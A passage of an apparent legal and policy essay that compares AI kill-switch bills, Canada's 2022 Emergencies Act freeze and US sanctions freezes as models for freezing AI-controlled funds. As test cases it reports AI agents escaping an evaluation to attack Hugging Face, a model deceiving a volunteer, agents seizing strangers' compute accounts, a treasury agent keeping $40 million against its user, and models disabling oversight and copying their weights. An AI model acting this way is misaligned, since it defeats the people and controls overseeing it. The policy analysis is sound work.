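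The words "has occurred" mean that the Secretary can issue an order only after the triggering event, although the bill requires little proof of it. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the phrase "credible risk" appears in a passage about tools that companies might have to build, not in the order power. The timing requirement matters little under the behaviour limbs, since a system that has subverted its monitoring may not yet have hurt anyone, but under the harm limb the Secretary has to wait for ten deaths.

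Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, the same period as in SB 53. The power to issue overnight orders is not much use if the official who holds it learns of an event two weeks late. Another clause may weaken the orders. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception covers the whole section of law, including the emergency power. A company whose kill switch failed during an emergency could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch before the penalty of up to $20 million a day applied.

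### The exclusion for testing

The bill does not count any of the four kinds of incident if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment but does not define "other structured testing".

This may exclude the event the sponsors cited. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI's statement that the intrusion "occurred during an internal evaluation". The government could reply that a test stops being controlled once the agents get out, so the attack was no longer red-teaming. But a company's lawyers could rely on the vaguer phrase alone, and an exercise with set tasks and an automatic scorer is structured by any ordinary meaning. The government's better argument is that the attack was "outside" the test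 in scope, even though it happened while the test was running, because the test was about hacking a simulated target and the agents attacked a real company. A court could rule either way, which is a problem for an official who has to decide within hours.

The likely explanation is timing. The text is time-stamped 13 July, the last day of the intrusion and three days before Hugging Face announced it. The drafters were presumably thinking of laboratory tests that researchers set up to see whether models will misbehave. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute argues for the bill partly with the same kind of evidence, pointing to models that tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers "in controlled testing".

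The law needs some exclusion for testing. If each of OpenAI's 80-odd alleged losses of control in testing counted, the Secretary would have a standing power over the company. The law would also punish careful companies more than careless ones, because careful companies find more incidents. SB 53's exception for evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour is more precise, but it still left room for dispute over Hugging Face. A drafter could instead exempt conduct for as long as it affected only people and organisations that had agreed to take part in the test, and their systems. Hugging Face had not agreed, and neither had the volunteer whom Claude Mythos 5 deceived.

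### Orders that nobody can carry out

The Secretary can give orders only to a "covered entity". A company qualifies if it operates the AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power. Companies whose systems serve only personal, academic or non-commercial uses are exempt. Each year, the Secretary would update the definitions of covered companies and systems, but not the definition of an incident, contrary to Roll Call's account. California's yearly review also leaves out the definition of an incident.

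These limits spare small businesses the cost of building shutdown systems, which is reasonable for most purposes, but they fail in the case that worries people most, where a model obtains its own weights. The bill lists this as an example of a loss-of-control scenario, so the Secretary could order the developer to shut the model down. The developer would switch off its own copy, but the copy on rented servers would keep running. The companies renting out those servers would usually not be covered entities, so the Secretary could not give them orders. A developer that only publishes its weights for download might not be a covered entity either.

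A stablecoin's issuer could freeze the copy's money without controlling the model or even knowing which model it is, so a freeze law should not borrow the Kill Switch Act's list of who must obey. It also should not borrow the requirement that the system cost $100 million to develop. The freight company's duty manager could show an official the wallet and the forty transfers on Saturday night, but neither of them could have worked out the cost of the computing power behind the agent.

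### A power that officials have already improvised

Lieu and Moran mainly argue that no law requires companies to be able to shut down their models, or lets the government openly order a shutdown. Lieu named "executing financial transactions" among the things AI systems now do. His office also cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but the question was about companies having that capability, which is easier to support than giving a government official the power to use it.

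Their better evidence is the export-control episode of June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, that allowed the model to identify and exploit security flaws. The Commerce Department responded by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The department lifted the controls later that month. Officials had stretched an export power because they wanted to stop a model and had no power written for that purpose.

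LawAI treats the decision as the abrupt creation of a licensing system and concludes that Congress urgently needs to legislate. Others in the industry worry about officials cutting off access on a whim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That summary of Politico's reporting describes "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between the administration and the company. The Kill Switch Act addresses LawAI's concern better than the industry's. It would give officials an explicit power and require them to explain themselves to Congress, but a Secretary acting in bad faith could easily meet a standard based on what the Secretary "determines".

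The trigger also probably would not have covered the June episode. Human researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, possibly as red-teaming, and the model was not pursuing a goal of its own. Lieu's office presents the bill as addressing both the Hugging Face intrusion and the Fable 5 shutdown, yet on a strict reading neither would be a covered incident. The requirement to keep a kill switch would still have helped in both cases, but the power to issue orders might have been unavailable. Officials could then have gone back to export law.

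### Anthropic's draft and its higher bar

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft depends on damage that has not happened yet, whereas the Kill Switch Act depends on what a system has already done and mostly ignores the damage.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the leaked bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine companies' models and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk they found. Commerce could then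 ask a federal judge in Washington for an order. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

Anthropic had proposed a looser standard four months earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a framework under which governments could block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", even if the harm was not imminent. Quartz (2026) lists four categories of risk in that framework, including AI-accelerated AI development, which is not among the three causes in the draft's blocking power. The draft's requirement that harm be imminent is the more important difference, because a judge could accept that a model was dangerous and still refuse to block it if nobody could show that the danger was close.

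The thresholds drew the most public anger. Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) objects that the draft would permit dozens of projected deaths before the government could intervene. The headline is unfair in one respect, since the draft requires only a risk of deaths. But the objection holds for smaller dangers, because the government could not use this power even if everyone agreed that a model was about to kill 40 people. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the figures came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He also pointed out that the thresholds don't limit the company's liability or the government's other powers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes the reply and answers it point by point.

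Anthropic's draft would let the government act only when harm is imminent and meets thresholds that California wrote for a reporting duty. Like SB 53, it limits its scope by the size of the disaster, which is the wrong criterion. Politico noted that none of the summer's AI incidents appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

The procedure would probably matter more than the number. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, notes that the draft does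 not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The earlier calculation of when to act shows the effect of this omission. If blocking a popular model by mistake cost $250 million, and a real event cost the draft's minimum of $1 billion, a judge should act once the probability of a real event reaches 20%. A judge who weighed only the cost of a mistaken order would be treating the loss from a real event as zero, which would raise the threshold to 100%. No judge who had just heard evidence about 50 deaths would go that far. But American civil courts normally require a preponderance of the evidence, so the threshold could easily end up at 50% or higher when the losses justify acting at 20%.

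Cimino said that Anthropic wanted courts to move quickly, as they can for urgent workplace dangers, and that the power to stop an AI system should be protected against abuse without a bar "so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace safety law he has in mind, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants courts to be able to take a model offline in the same way, before hearing arguments. Letting a judge order a halt of a few days on modest evidence, but requiring much better evidence to extend it, would address most of Cimino's concern about abuse and most of Mowshowitz's concern about delay.

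Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they examined could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome checks. In most cases the government would learn about a company mainly from their findings, so lax checks would weaken the trigger itself. Critics also object to who wrote the draft. Hashim thinks the company's business interests won out over its safety concerns. He also describes the company as wanting protection after a capricious executive branch had targeted it, which is plausible given the events of June.

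A clause can be good even if a regulated company wrote it, though that is a reason to read it closely. Requiring a judge to approve an order would have prevented the June shutdown, or at least exposed the reasons for it, and would also protect Anthropic's competitors. The ban on any other official suspending a model is harder to defend on those grounds. Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that it could leave courts with less power to restrict frontier models than they have now. Cimino called the draft's wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

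### Other triggers under discussion

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is the bill that critics most often set against Anthropic's draft. It too would let the government stop the deployment of risky models, but it separates what companies must report from what officials may act on, a split that Arnold and Llerena's reasoning supports. Its own definition of a "critical safety incident" has four alternative tests, three of which require no harm. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, a clear improvement on the Kill Switch Act's 15 days. Officials could intervene only in much larger events. The weakness is that they would learn of some events but have no power to act on them. A treasury agent keeping $40 million would probably be one of these events.

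The November 2026 outline of the SAFE AI Act uses a much shorter phrase, "serious and immediate danger". "Immediate" raises the same problem as Anthropic's "imminent". "Serious" has no number attached, so an official could act on a danger to 40 people, or to four. The phrase doesn't mention how an AI system behaves or whether anyone can control it, so on its own it would also cover a chemical leak. If it were used to freeze AI-controlled funds, the government could reach any fund run by an agent whose owners were doing something officials considered dangerous, which could plausibly include a protest blocking the road to a hospital.

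Two similar proposals come from outside Congress, one in California in November for emergency shutdown authority and a UK amendment on shutting down data centres. Unlike an order to a developer, an order to a data centre could stop an escaped copy if someone knew where it was running, but it would also stop every other customer's work in the building. Freezing one wallet address affects fewer other people, provided that the address belongs to the agent and not to someone it has paid.

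### The six test cases

The table assumes that each model was expensive enough and each developer large enough for the bills to apply, which favours the bills. The Anthropic column is based on press accounts of the draft.

| Test case | Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Behaviour fits, but the testing exclusion probably applies | A cyberattack, but with little sign of a risk on the scale of $1 billion or 50 casualties |
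| Mythos 5 and the software project | Behaviour fits, but the testing exclusion probably applies | Not met; the harm was far too small |
| Strangers' accounts used for computing power | Depends on whether "goal" includes the means an agent chooses | Not met; the harm was far too small |
| Treasury agent keeping $40 million | Met, as a loss-of-control scenario | Not met; 4% of the money threshold, and it defied its user rather than its developer |
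| Knight Capital | Not met in 2012; a modern AI version would meet the harm limb | Not met; no listed cause |
| Protest group's fund | Not met on a fair reading, but the interference limb is open to abuse | Not met |

Anthropic's draft correctly excludes both cases that should stay out, but it misses all four candidates. SB 53 gives the same result, because the draft borrowed its numbers. The draft appears to be slightly narrower, though. SB 53 covers a model that evades the control of its "developer or user", and the treasurer is a user, but accounts of the draft mention only the developer.

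The Kill Switch Act handles the treasury agent better and Knight worse. It would cover a modern trading agent that lost more than $460 million through a faulty update, because the agent would have caused over $100 million in damage through conduct nobody intended. That may well be deliberate, since suspending a faulty trading model could be sensible. But in a freeze law, the same test would let officials lock up the firm's money just when it needed to pay for the shares it had bought.

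The interference limb also fails to specify whose orders count. In the protest case, if the organisers left their agent running after a lawful police order to turn it off, an official could call that interference with an instruction to shut down. The agent's developer would then receive an order to cut off the group's account. Requiring that the AI system itself resist its operator's instruction would prevent this.

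The bill's trigger would cover the treasury agent, but its remedy could make things worse. All the measures it lists restrict or stop the system, and a shutdown could leave the $40 million inaccessible. The duty to preserve weights and records might not prevent this, because an agent can store its keys somewhere the developer never sees. An official with the power to both freeze the funds and stop the agent would do better to have the issuer block the addresses first, and leave the agent running until the company had recovered the keys.

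## Canada's 2022 freeze of protesters' bank accounts

None of the American bills has been used, so their wording is untested, but Canada has frozen money under a law that defines what counts as an emergency. In February 2022 its government invoked the Emergencies Act against protests over COVID-19 rules, and banks froze about 257 accounts without a court order. A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the events met the Act's definition of an emergency. Two courts have since ruled that they did not, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal.

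### A trigger with another law's definition inside it

The Emergencies Act of 1988 replaced the War Measures Act, under which the government's own proclamation counted as conclusive proof that a war, invasion or insurrection existed. Ministers had used the older law during a crisis over kidnappings in Quebec in 1970, and courts had almost no way to review the decision. Parliament wanted the new law to be harder to abuse, so a "public order emergency" has to satisfy several linked conditions:

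- The cabinet must believe "on reasonable grounds" that the emergency exists and calls for special temporary measures.
- The emergency must arise from "threats to the security of Canada".
- It must also be a "national emergency", which means an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The situation has to endanger lives, health or safety on a scale beyond a province's capacity or authority, or threaten the government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territory.

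The Act takes its definition of "threats to the security of Canada" from the statute of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic spy agency, where the phrase helps determine what the agency may investigate. The definition covers espionage, sabotage, covert foreign interference, political violence, and attempts to overthrow the government. Only political violence was relevant in 2022. That category requires activities that support the threat or use of "serious violence against persons or property" for a political, religious or ideological purpose. The definition does not mention economic damage. Lawful protest is exempt, unless people carry it on "in conjunction with" one of the listed activities.

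An early version of the bill would have let the cabinet act whenever it was "of the opinion" that an emergency existed. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) recounts that legislators replaced those words with "reasonable grounds", and that Perrin Beatty, the minister in charge of the bill, told them the change would let people ask a court whether the government had such grounds.

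### How the freeze worked

The protest began with truck drivers who objected to a new vaccination requirement for crossing the US border. Thousands of people and hundreds of vehicles reached Ottawa on 28 January 2022 and blocked much of the city centre for about three weeks. Other groups blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge in Ontario, which carries 30% of Canada's road trade with the United States.

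| Date (February 2022) | Protests | Government and banks |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Police clear the Ambassador Bridge | The cabinet leaves the decision to the prime minister, Justin Trudeau |
| 14 | Police announce the seizure of 14 firearms at a blockade in Coutts, Alberta, and charge four people with conspiracy to commit murder | The government proclaims a public order emergency |
| 15 | The Coutts crossing reopens | The government orders banks to freeze accounts, and police start sending them names |
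| 17–21 | Police arrest 196 people in Ottawa and remove 115 vehicles | On 21 February the House of Commons confirms the proclamation, and police tell banks that they no longer believe the people they named are taking part |
| 23 | | The government revokes the proclamation, which ends the freeze |

The financial order required banks, credit unions, insurers, crowdfunding sites and other companies to stop dealing in any property of a "designated person", including virtual currency, and to stop providing that person with financial services. A designated person was anyone engaged "directly or indirectly" in activities that a companion regulation prohibited. These included joining or travelling to an assembly likely to breach the peace by seriously disrupting trade or traffic, and providing property to support one. The Federal Court of Appeal noted that the ban on support covered people who gave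 food or water to peaceful protesters while others blocked the road.

Some names came from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force. Denis Beaudoin, the officer who ran the process, said the information mainly concerned people whom the Ottawa and Ontario police had already identified as suspects, and trucks and other vehicles in central Ottawa. Nobody contacted the suspects before sharing their details.

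The order also required each company to determine for itself, continually, whether any of its customers were designated persons. If it had "reason to believe" that a customer was, it had to report that customer's property and transactions to the RCMP or CSIS. The banks did not know how to identify these customers and asked the RCMP, which said it could try to provide the names of people it had arrested. Otherwise, it told them to "leverage the news" and use public information, including social media.

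The RCMP disclosed information on about 57 people and organisations, which led to the freezing of about 257 accounts. Isabelle Jacques, a finance department official, told MPs on 22 February that the frozen accounts held about C$7.8 million. The order was in effect for eight days, but many people probably regained their money sooner, because the police had withdrawn the names before it ended. The order gave nobody a way to challenge a designation.

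### Two readings of the same words

David Vigneault, then the director of CSIS, told the public inquiry that his agency had never assessed the protests as a threat to the security of Canada under its own statute. Yet he had advised Trudeau to invoke the Emergencies Act, according to the National Observer's *CSIS director supported decision to invoke Emergencies Act, inquiry hears* (2022). These positions are compatible, since he could think that the country needed emergency measures even though the events did not fit his agency's definition.

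The prime minister's final written advice came from the Clerk of the Privy Council, the country's most senior civil servant. In her memorandum, she reported no current evidence of significant involvement by extremist groups. She still concluded that the unrest fitted the statutory definition, but warned that this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge". She promised to send a more detailed threat assessment separately. On 14 February she asked for an alternative assessment, but the government issued the proclamation before anyone had prepared it.

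In court, the government argued that the same words could have a broader meaning in the Emergencies Act. The CSIS statute limits when spies may investigate people, while the Emergencies Act lets ministers restore order. The government said that applying the agency's reading to both would be tantamount to letting CSIS decide when to declare an emergency. The argument has some force, because although a spy agency should not watch people merely for disrupting trade, that is no obvious reason to stop a cabinet from dealing with closed border crossings.

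The Federal Court of Appeal rejected the government's argument that context changes the definition's meaning, partly because nine other federal statutes borrow the same definition, which could then have up to eleven meanings. The judges added that a difference in context would favour a stricter reading of the Emergencies Act. CSIS cannot detain people and needs a warrant for any measure that would limit a constitutional right, while the Emergencies Act lets the cabinet restrict travel and assembly and create new crimes without a judge's approval. The second point is more persuasive because it accepts the government's premise that context matters and shows that context supports a stricter reading.

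### The inquiry and the courts

The Emergencies Act requires a public inquiry after each use. Judge Paul Rouleau, who led this one, heard 76 witnesses and reported in February 2023 that the government had met the Act's very high threshold. According to CTV News' *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, commission finds*, he found "credible and compelling evidence" for a belief that was both subjectively and objectively reasonable. He thought reasonable people could disagree about open-ended terms such as "threat" and "serious". He described the freeze as a highly effective and proportionate way to persuade protesters to leave without force.

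Rouleau was asked to examine the circumstances and the measures, and his conclusions did not bind any court. In January 2024 Federal Court judge Richard Mosley ruled that the proclamation was unlawful. He described reasonable grounds as the point where "credibly-based probability replaces suspicion", and required an objective basis in compelling and credible information. Apart from the weapons at Coutts, which police had already dealt with under ordinary criminal law, he found only vague reports of violence. He accepted that the harm to trade was real but found that it was not serious violence. He also found that the other provinces were coping and that only Ottawa had reached an impasse.

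Mosley added that the government's other reasons, such as the economic harm, would have been enough if Parliament had left "threats to the security of Canada" undefined. He suggested that a definition written to restrain a spy agency might be a poor test for emergency powers, but said he could not rewrite the statute. The evidence and the standard of proof were the same either way, so the definition alone changed his answer on whether there was a threat.

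Three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling on 16 January 2026. They held that serious violence against people means at least bodily harm, and that serious violence against property does not include purely economic losses. They warned that a looser reading could stifle protests that block pipelines or railways. Once the legal conditions are met, the cabinet can choose whether to use the power, and courts should give it a lot of room in that choice. The judges held that the cabinet has much less room in deciding whether the conditions are met, because that is an objective legal question.

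The two courts disagreed about the freeze itself. Mosley treated it as a seizure of property and found it unreasonable because police had acted on only a bare belief that someone qualified. The Court of Appeal held that the constitutional right against unreasonable search and seizure protects privacy, not the enjoyment of property. In its view, freezing an account is not a seizure because it reveals nothing about the customer to the police. The judges ruled only against the sharing of financial information, which happened without a warrant, prior approval by anyone neutral, or review. They called the suggestion that banks might rely on news and social media "troubling in the extreme".

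The ruling gives less protection against a freeze than the government's defeat suggests. Saskatchewan's attorney general argued that officials could not freeze accounts without due process, but the court declined to decide the point because the two litigants whose accounts had been frozen had not raised it. A Canadian law that froze AI-controlled funds without sharing personal data might therefore pass the privacy test while giving owners no hearing. Any right to a hearing would have to be in the freeze law itself.

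Freezing an account under the order also depended on two separate findings. The cabinet had to find that an emergency existed, under definitions that legislators had argued over for months. Someone then had to find that a particular account belonged to a person involved, and the order left much of this to bank employees with almost no guidance. A freeze on AI-controlled funds would have the same weakness if the law defined loss of control carefully but then told stablecoin issuers to block "any wallet the system controls". To avoid this, the freight company's official would need to name the addresses and record why she believed the agent held their keys.

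### The government's best case

The Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant’s Memorandum of Argument* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, begins with the situation ministers faced on 14 February 2022. Six blockades had appeared at or near border crossings in just over two weeks, nobody could predict the next one, and police had just found a cache of weapons and evidence of an alleged plot to kill officers. The government argues that Parliament chose the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" rather than a balance of probabilities because emergencies move quickly. It says the courts should have asked whether ministers acted reasonably in finding such grounds, but instead decided for themselves whether the grounds existed, which it calls "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight".

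Mosley gave this complaint some support. He wrote that he might have agreed that the Act was necessary if he had been at the cabinet table, and he acknowledged that he was judging with hindsight and a fuller record. But the evidence that hurt the government most already existed when it acted. CSIS had reached its view, and the Clerk's memorandum contained a warning. Brenda Lucki, the head of the RCMP, had written to the public safety minister's office that police had "not yet exhausted all available tools". She had not been able to present that view to ministers at their meeting on 13 February.

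The government has a stronger argument about what the definition leaves out. It says that under the Court of Appeal's reading, even a complete blockade of the country's ports might not count as serious violence, although it could stop deliveries of medicine, food and fuel. If so, the Act would miss an event that most people would want an emergency law to cover. The same reading also leaves out most of what made the Ambassador Bridge blockade urgent, since more than $390 million of trade normally crosses the bridge each day. The Court of Appeal answered that Parliament can amend the definition. That is better than letting ministers widen it whenever it seems too narrow, because the definition would then not really limit them.

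The government also says that the measures worked. The protests did lose momentum after 15 February, but this is weak evidence that the freeze was responsible. Police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge before banks received any names, the Coutts crossing reopened on the day of the order, and police in Ottawa made 196 arrests and removed 115 vehicles within the same week.

Bronskill (2026) reports in *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act in 2022* that the court, as usual, gave no reasons for taking the case. It will also hear cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups. One of them, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, had opposed the government's request to appeal, saying the government was repeating arguments it had already lost, according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*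 (2026). The association accepts that extraordinary powers are sometimes necessary, but wants courts to ensure that governments don't use them arbitrarily.

Judges in other countries may be less strict with governments than Canada's have been so far. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) observes that common law courts have usually deferred to governments that declare emergencies. A freeze law could reduce this uncertainty by requiring courts to decide for themselves what the trigger's words mean, while giving officials more leeway on disputed facts in the first few days.

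### Borrowing a definition from another law

Borrowing the CSIS definition had an advantage in 1988, because Parliament had recently debated it at length and it gave courts a firm test to apply. If the two courts are right, the definition also worked as legislators hoped, because it exposed that ministers had stretched the power to events the Emergencies Act was not meant to cover. The drawback was that CSIS, an agency with a different job, already had its own way of reading the words. Once CSIS had said that the protests did not meet its test, ministers could proceed only by arguing that the words meant something else in the Emergencies Act or that they had better evidence.

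A freeze law that defined its trigger by reference to California's "critical safety incident" would create the same difficulty. The state's Office of Emergency Services has already said that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold for a report. An official who froze funds over a similar event would have to explain why the same words covered it this time. Such a reference also usually follows later amendments to the law it cites. If California narrowed the definition to reduce companies' paperwork, it would also narrow the freeze power, perhaps without anyone noticing.

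Rouleau recommended removing the link to the CSIS definition because it gave the agency's view "outsized importance". A critic in The Hub, a Canadian commentary site, replies that the link was deliberate, since Beatty wanted a more objective basis for an emergency than the government's opinion. Both have a point, but removing the link would be safe only if Parliament replaced it with its own definition. Without a definition, Mosley would have found that economic harm satisfied the phrase. Drafters of a freeze law should therefore write the whole definition into the law, even if they borrow most of the wording.

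Drafters should be especially careful with any exemption for protest. The CSIS definition protects lawful protest unless it is carried on "in conjunction with" activities such as support for serious violence, and the government's proclamation used that phrase to link the blockades to such activities. The proclamation also declared that the emergency existed throughout Canada, so weapons found in one Alberta town helped to justify freezing the accounts of people parked in Ottawa. An exemption with the same wording would not reliably protect the hypothetical protest fund, because one violent supporter might be enough to defeat it. It would be safer to make the trigger depend on what the agent holding the money has done, regardless of who else is at the protest.

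### When the experts do not certify

CSIS had the most experience with the definition, but the cabinet decided whether it had been met. Giving CSIS the final decision would have been a poor solution, because declaring an emergency involves judgments about public order, the economy and civil liberties that voters should be able to hold someone responsible for. But the Act did not require the cabinet to obtain the agency's opinion on the definition, or to explain any disagreement with it.

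The Court of Appeal came close to adding such a duty. It said that the agency's assessment was not binding but should have carried substantial weight, and it treated the decision to act before the alternative assessment was ready as a critical factor. The ruling came almost four years after ministers had acted, too late to guide them. A freeze law could instead require a written opinion from a named body on whether the facts meet the definition, and published reasons from any certifier who departs from it. The opinion would need a deadline, so that a slow expert could not block an urgent freeze. If no opinion arrived within, say, six hours, the certifier could freeze the funds anyway, but would need an opinion to extend the freeze beyond 72 hours.

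The named body's opinion on an AI system would probably deserve less weight at first than CSIS's did, because CSIS had applied its definition for decades and no government body has comparable experience of deciding whether an AI system is out of control. One body would also rarely know everything that matters. In Canada, CSIS could assess the threat, but the police knew best whether existing laws were enough, and the provinces knew their own capacity. Most provinces told the federal government on 14 February that they did not need the Act, and the Court of Appeal found that the government's stated reasons never properly dealt with their objections. In the freight company's case, the equivalent questions would go to someone who can read the agent's logs and to the stablecoin's issuer, who knows whether blocking the addresses would work.

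The law should also specify which documents the certifier must keep for a court. In Canada, the certifier was formally the Governor in Council, which is the Governor General acting on ministers' advice. The government argues that this body is legally separate from the cabinet and that judges should have considered only the papers formally put before it. The courts treated the two as the same in practice and admitted more evidence, including Lucki's email and the CSIS testimony. If the Supreme Court accepts the government's view, a certifier could keep an inconvenient expert opinion from later review by leaving it out of the formal file.

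## US sanctions freezes: the proof they need and the owner they assume

The US Treasury freezes money far more routinely than Canada did in 2022, usually under emergencies that presidents declared years earlier. Its main authority is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses against terrorist groups, drug traffickers and hackers. The Act does not mention AI, but OFAC could already use it to freeze some AI-controlled funds. However, it applies only where a foreign person has a stake in the money, and two courts have ruled that OFAC needed a warrant to freeze the assets of American charities.

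### How a sanctions freeze works

OFAC usually freezes money in four steps:

1. The president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States.
2. The president signs an executive order describing whose property to block, which is the Act's word for freezing it. One such order covers people who give financial support to terrorists.
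3. OFAC finds that a particular person or organisation fits the description and adds the name to a public list.
4. Banks, exchanges and everyone else under US jurisdiction must stop dealing in that person's property.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the threat must have a foreign source, and the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* requires the property to be something "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The Act doesn't define an "unusual and extraordinary" threat, so a president could probably declare an emergency over runaway AI systems abroad. But each new threat needs its own declaration, so officials could not simply rely on an emergency declared over terrorism.

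The Act also protects anyone who freezes property under it in good faith from liability. A freeze law for AI-controlled funds should do the same, because a stablecoin issuer asked to freeze a wallet at short notice will worry that the wallet's owner will sue.

### Foreign owners and American agents

Suppose the freight company is American, its agent runs on an American developer's model, and the servers the agent has been renting are in Virginia. The threat has no foreign source, so a block would fail at the first step. Officials often would not know this in time. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not tell whether its attacker was foreign, and the attack turned out to be a test conducted by a company in San Francisco.

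The property test is much easier to pass. OFAC defines an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". In *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (N.D. Ohio 2009), Judge James Carr found that a Toledo charity's assets met the test because its president was a foreign national, and held that the foreign national need not come from a country under sanctions. The freight company's wallet might therefore pass if the company had a Canadian president but would fail if it had an American one, even if the agent did exactly the same thing.

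The government could also use this breadth against the protest group. If one of its three organisers were a foreign national, its donation fund might pass the property test as easily as KindHearts did. The government would still need a declared emergency with a substantial foreign source, but a few large donations from abroad might help it argue that there was one.

An innocent owner creates a different problem. IEEPA doesn't require the owner to have done anything wrong, but executive orders usually describe misconduct, and the manufacturer whose treasury agent kept $40 million has committed none. If OFAC listed the company anyway, all its property would be blocked, including its payroll account. A new executive order could instead block only the addresses the agent controls, and OFAC could then license the company to recover its tokens. That might work quite well if the manufacturer had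 a foreign parent, but IEEPA would probably not apply if it were wholly American.

The hardest case is one where no person can be found. OFAC lists persons, meaning individuals and entities. Since 2018 it has also published cryptocurrency addresses, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026), but as identifying information for listed persons. An agent that earned its own money on rented servers would have an address but no name. If officials could not connect anyone to the wallet, they could not show that a foreign national had an interest in it.

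A government lawyer might ask a court to read the Act broadly, since Congress wrote it before anyone imagined such an agent. That argument looks less promising after the Supreme Court's most recent reading of the Act, in February 2026, which held that the power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to impose tariffs. The Court relied on the meaning of "regulate" and the words around it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The word "block" is clear enough to cover a freeze, but the government would need a broad reading of "foreign" and "national".

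### Freezing first and investigating afterwards

IEEPA does not set a standard of proof. In practice, the Treasury needs only "reason to believe" that someone fits an executive order's description, a lower standard than a preponderance of the evidence.

OFAC can also freeze funds before it reaches that point. In October 2001 Congress added the words "block during the pendency of an investigation" to the Act, and the Treasury needs only to assert that it is investigating whether to list someone. Because the trigger is the officials' own decision to investigate, they can act very quickly. This would suit a case where they can't yet tell whether a thief or a runaway AI agent is moving the funds. But the Act doesn't limit how long the investigation can last.

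OFAC froze the assets of the charity KindHearts, including about $1 million in bank accounts, on 19 February 2006, while it investigated whether the charity supported Hamas. The charity's lawyer challenged the freeze in April and received no reply for more than a year. In May 2007 OFAC announced that it had provisionally decided to list the charity. KindHearts then sent 28 pages of argument and 1,369 pages of evidence, which OFAC later said it had "misplaced". The charity could not operate during this time, and OFAC never made a final decision.

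The government argued that it had acted on reasonable suspicion and that a freeze was not a "seizure", so the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures, did not apply. Some earlier courts had agreed that a freeze is not a seizure because it does not transfer ownership. Carr held that those courts had used the wrong test, because the government seizes property when it meaningfully interferes with someone's possession of it. If holding a traveller's luggage for 90 minutes is a seizure, he reasoned, an indefinite freeze must be one too. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal took the opposite view in 2026.

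Because the freeze was a seizure, OFAC needed a judge's warrant and probable cause. Carr rejected the two exceptions that might have excused it:

- Officials can sometimes search without a warrant where there is a special need beyond ordinary policing, as at borders and roadside checkpoints. Those searches have built-in limits on place or scope. OFAC's power has none, and it picks out individual suspects much as the police do.
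- Officials can act without a warrant in an emergency, but OFAC had investigated KindHearts before freezing its assets. Nothing suggested that the charity was about to move its money unlawfully, or even knew that a freeze was coming.

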